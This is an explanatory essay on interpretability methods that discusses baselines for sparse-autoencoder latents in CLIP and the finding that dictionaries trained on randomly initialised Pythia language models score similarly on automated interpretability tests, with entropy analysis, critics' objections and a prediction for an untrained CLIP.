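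All the scored tests in the paper use language models or synthetic data. The paper also compares rarely active latents in a smaller CLIP model with latents from untrained copies of the dictionaries. It shows grids of images for this comparison but gives no scores, and the researchers say the difference is not always sharp. The grids are hard to interpret because an untrained latent has no learned threshold, so the few selected for being active this rarely may not be typical of random directions.

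### The baseline that a CLIP comparison needs

A useful baseline would threshold random directions in the same way as neurons, so that each direction is active as often as the latents it is compared with. It should include three sets of directions.

1. **Uniform random directions.** These use no information about CLIP's activations. Any selectivity comes from the way CLIP arranges images and from the threshold.
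2. **Random directions that follow the data.** One can draw them by adding up many centred activation vectors with random positive and negative weights. They lean towards the directions along which images vary most.
3. **Principal components.** These are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. The output projection has 768 of them, or 1,536 units if each counts in both signs.

The second set is necessary because a latent could beat uniform directions just by lying outside the parts of the space where images hardly vary. In the early CLIP dictionary from 2024, about half of the latents outside the ultra-rare cluster aligned with the output of some MLP neuron more closely than any of the uniform random vectors did. The SAE may have found something CLIP uses, but random directions that follow the data might also align more closely than uniform ones.

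It isn't obvious in advance whether uniform random directions or ones that follow the data will be harder to beat. In layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK dictionaries with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing when the random directions were uniform and 0.61 when they followed the data. With a frozen decoder, the scores were 0.67 and 0.69 respectively.

Comparing SAE latents with principal components tests whether interpretable directions require sparse training. Principal components are computed from the same activations as the SAE, but PCA doesn't favour directions on which few images have high values. Their scores should be reported by rank as well as on average, because the last components contain little variance and could pull the average down. The first component doesn't dominate in CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński found that it explained 7% of the variance in the smaller CLIP model.

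A comparison of best scores also needs as many random directions as latents. For average scores, a thousand directions in each frequency range would probably be enough. In the earlier hypothetical example, latents scored 0.20 and thresholded neurons scored 0.08. If random directions also scored 0.08, CLIP's coordinate axes would have no advantage over them, and the SAE's directions would account for the remaining 0.12. If principal components scored 0.15, 0.07 of that 0.12 could be gained without sparse training.

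No published study of CLIP seems to have run this baseline. Dreyer and colleagues compared latents with principal components, but they counted distinct labels, and the sets they compared were very different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses principal components to limit how far fine-tuning can change CLIP. It keeps 16 components to match the 16 latents active per image in its SAE. But the active latents can differ between images while the components are fixed, and the experiment doesn't measure selectivity.

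*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automated score for convolutional networks, based on human judgement, that applies equally to neurons, principal components, sparse coding and k-means. A score like this could be used alongside the MS for CLIP if thresholds were set at equal activation frequency.

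## Do dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised network look interpretable too?

Dictionaries trained on randomly initialised language models do look interpretable when judged by an automated score. In one published sample, latents from networks with random weights score between 0.84 and 0.87 on average, and latents from the trained network average 0.85, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. But the random networks' latents mostly respond to a single word or part of a word, while some latents from the trained network's later layers respond to a topic. A brief search found no test of this kind for CLIP.

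This test trains a dictionary normally on a randomly initialised network, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used dictionaries with frozen random parts on a trained network. If the latents still look interpretable, that can't be because of anything the network learned.

### An early test on a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. To check their results, they also trained a dictionary on a version of the model with random weights. Many of that dictionary's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to a seemingly arbitrary part of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the team could not find an interpretation of them that made much sense.

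They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. They judged this by eye on a very small model, but published the latents so that readers could check.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on much larger networks, this time using scores. They used five models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models made for research. For each model, they trained dictionaries on the residual stream of five variants.

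- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
- **Step 0.** The model's original weights before any training.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings.** Random numbers replace every weight matrix. They follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings.** The same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights.
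- **Control.** The trained model, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so "vegetables" never has the same embedding twice.

The main dictionaries are all TopK, with an expansion factor of 64, k = 32 and 100 million tokens of training text. In the largest model, each of the 262,144 latents is active on an average of 0.012% of tokens. The trained and random variants of each model share these settings, so differences in width, L0 or average activation frequency can't bias the comparison between them.

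Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. The fuzzing score is the probability that the model ranks an example with correctly highlighted tokens above one with incorrectly highlighted tokens. Scores were similar for the trained and random variants and near chance for the control. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

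The paper plots these results as curves, but its appendix lists scores for 16 latents per variant of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The table gives their averages. Entropy measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens.

| Network | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
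| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each cell averages only eight latents, so differences in fuzzing score below about 0.1 could easily be chance. The drop in the trained network's score in later layers is probably real, because it also appears in the curves for 100 latents per layer. In those layers, the random networks may score higher than the trained one.

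The control is easy to outscore, however. It removes any fixed link between a token and its vector, so hardly any description could predict where its latents are active. Even a network that passed each token's vector along unchanged would score well above it. The finding that the random networks resemble the trained one more than the control is therefore weak on its own, and the similarity between the trained and random networks' scores is a stronger result.

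The result holds for expansion factors from 16 to 128 on the 160-million-parameter model, and for dictionaries trained on ten times as much text on two of the models. For the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained very small dictionaries, with an expansion factor of 2 and k = 4. These reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores, so the score depends little on how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations.

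### Latents for words and latents for subjects

Heap and colleagues suspected that the scores hid a difference in how abstract the latents were. Their measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t, counted over the examples that activate it most. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. The more evenly its activation spreads over different tokens, the higher the entropy. Values in the sample of 80 latents run from 0 to 0.74.

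Entropy rises from the early layers to the later ones in the trained network but stays low throughout the random networks. A typical latent from layer 24 of a re-randomised network responds only to the word "vegetables", with an entropy of 0 and a fuzzing score of 0.96. One latent in layer 16 of the trained network responds mainly to text about funerals and mourning. It has an entropy of 0.54 and still gets a fuzzing score of 0.87.

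The control's latents have high entropy because they respond to unrelated tokens, so high entropy doesn't mean that a latent is abstract. Low entropy can also be misleading, since a latent that responded to "record" only in sports reports would have an entropy of 0 but would depend on context. Entropy is more informative alongside the interpretability score. When Heap and colleagues plotted one against the other, the random networks' latents scored lower the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores.

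*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents in five models and finds that single-token latents are concentrated in layer 0. If this also holds for Pythia, single-token latents deep in a network would suggest that its layers have done little processing of the text.

The printed examples also raise doubts about the fuzzing test. In layer 28 of the trained network, all five examples for one latent mention the company Procter & Gamble, but the automated description mentions only fragments of words, and the latent scores 0.71. In a re-randomised network, a latent that responds to the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude", yet it scores 0.95. Either a latent can pass the test with a wrong description, or the appendix has paired some descriptions with the wrong latents.

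### Why an untrained network can yield clear latents

Like a single random direction, a random layer gives similar inputs similar values. Groups in the data are therefore still present in the layer's activations, and a dictionary can learn them.

Suppose we describe a picture with four numbers: the amount of red in its left and right halves, then the amount of blue in each. We have two pictures of sunsets and two of the sea. The network has one layer, which multiplies the four numbers by a matrix and then applies a ReLU. The matrix's entries were chosen by coin tosses, and its rows are (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, −1).

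| Picture | Input | After the random matrix | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset 1 | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (7, 1, −7) | (7, 1, 0) |
| Sunset 2 | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (7, −1, −7) | (7, 0, 0) |
| Sea 1 | (0, 0, 4, 3) | (−1, 7, 1) | (0, 7, 1) |
| Sea 2 | (0, 0, 3, 4) | (1, 7, −1) | (1, 7, 0) |

After multiplication by the random matrix, the two sunset vectors are 2.0 apart and the two sea vectors 2.8, but every sunset is at least 10.4 from every sea picture. A dictionary with two latents, one active per picture, could use the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0) and reconstruct all but 2% of the vectors' total squared length. The first latent would respond only to the sunsets and the second only to the sea pictures, so both would look perfectly selective even though the network has learned nothing.

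With only three outputs, an unlucky matrix could merge the two groups, but this is very unlikely in larger layers. A layer with m outputs and independent, normally distributed random weights multiplies the squared distance between any two inputs by roughly the same factor, with a relative error of about √(2/m), or about 4% for 1,024 outputs.

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that each input already has only a few active features, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If an input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the feature activations, most of which are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W × noise. The same features are active, but their directions change from D to WD.

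The other explanation is that random layers themselves add sparsity. In the example above, the ReLU turned 5 of the 12 numbers into zeros. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise without such features. An SAE could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise at the same reconstruction quality. After both had passed through a random two-layer MLP, the difference was much smaller. So a random MLP seems to put even structureless input into a form that suits an SAE. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in the Pythia models.

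The first explanation takes an especially simple form for text. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest model's dictionaries have room for about five latents per token. Each token's embedding remains part of the residual stream's sum, so the current token's identity is probably among the easiest things for a dictionary to find, even deep in a random network.

### Critics and the revised paper

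The first version drew comparisons with a well-known experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. In the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, most of the criticism concerns the scoring. One commenter points out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. This would explain the similar scores without implying that the latents are similar. Another commenter would bet strongly that latents from random networks are much worse. The earlier result by Bricken and colleagues is also quoted in the thread as evidence that the basic finding was not new.

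One proposed counterexample is a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. A commenter says no dictionary would find such a latent in a random transformer, but this is uncertain because some transformers add a separate vector for each position, and even random vectors would leave a trace of position in the activations. The thread includes no test of the commenter's claim.

The objection about single tokens is largely correct, but Heap and colleagues had already made much the same point. In the first version of their paper, they included the entropy measure and noted that the random networks' latents did not become more complex in later layers. They were less careful in the abstract, where they wrote that random and trained transformers "produce similarly interpretable SAE latents" across model sizes and layers.

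The ICLR 2026 version has a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which emphasises the measures. The abstract now says that scores are similar "in many settings". Heap and colleagues also added the plots of entropy against score, results for the detection test, longer training runs and the 80 example latents with their scores. These additions make the result easier to accept and narrow it to the claim that the average score misses a difference visible in individual latents.

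### What to expect from an untrained CLIP

So far, the vision studies with random controls have randomised the dictionary while using trained networks. Li kept DINOv2 and SigLIP fixed and changed one part of the SAE in each control, and the CLIP images in *Sanity Checks* also come from a trained network. The rest of this subsection is therefore a prediction.

An untrained vision transformer turns each patch into a vector with a random matrix, so patches with similar pixels get similar vectors. The class token starts out the same for every picture. With small random weights, attention gives all patches nearly equal weight, so the class token receives roughly the average of their vectors. That average should preserve a picture's overall colour and brightness but little of its layout. It should also preserve some texture once the MLPs have processed the patches. Dictionaries trained on individual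 patches should preserve more information about position.

Latents from a randomly initialised network might respond to snow scenes, green lawns or objects on a white background. Sixteen such pictures could look coherent to a person, especially next to the mixed images that activate a neuron. Their DINOv2 scores would probably be much lower than those of pictures from a koala latent, because DINOv2 is trained to give similar embeddings to differently coloured and cropped versions of one picture. The scores should still exceed the neurons' 0.0135, since pictures that share a colour sometimes share content too. Blue pictures, for example, show the sea or the sky more often than chance.

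The effect could be weaker in image networks than in language models. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but two photographs hardly ever share identical patches. An untrained image network therefore has no equivalent of the latent for "vegetables", which responds to thousands of exact repetitions of one token. Its groups would lack sharp boundaries, as shades of blue do.

Researchers could check the prediction by scoring both dictionaries with DINOv2 and with a simple comparison of colours. The untrained network's latents should score relatively well on colour and poorly with DINOv2. For an image version of the entropy measure, researchers could test how accurately average colour, brightness and texture predict each latent's activation. A latent that these properties predict almost perfectly would be the counterpart of one that responds to a single token.

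### Learned concepts or groups in the data?

The latents that a dictionary finds in a random network reflect real structure in its activations. A random transformer still carries the identity of each token, so a latent for "vegetables" describes its activations correctly. But a clear latent is not enough to show that the network learned a computation. That requires other evidence, such as changing the latent and observing the effect on the network's output. A random network has no useful output to change, which is why Heap and colleagues consider the usual measure of a dictionary's effect on prediction meaningful only for the trained variant.

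The difference between neurons and latents within one trained CLIP is still real, since both are measured in the same network on the same images. But it doesn't show that training CLIP created what the latents respond to, because an untrained CLIP could have a gap too. If its neurons were active on nearly every image, they would also score about 0.0135 with DINOv2, whatever their weights, and a latent that responds to blue pictures would probably score higher.

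The useful measure is therefore how much larger the gap is in the trained network than in the untrained one. At equal width, the latents on CLIP's output projection average 0.16. If a dictionary with the same width and L0 averaged 0.05 on an untrained CLIP, the gaps would be about 0.147 for the trained network and 0.037 for the untrained one, so a quarter of the published gain would not depend on anything CLIP had learned. If the untrained latents averaged 0.02, the share would be only 4%. Matching the latents' individual activation frequencies would make the comparison stricter, but the simple version needs only one new dictionary, trained on a copy of CLIP with its weights reset.
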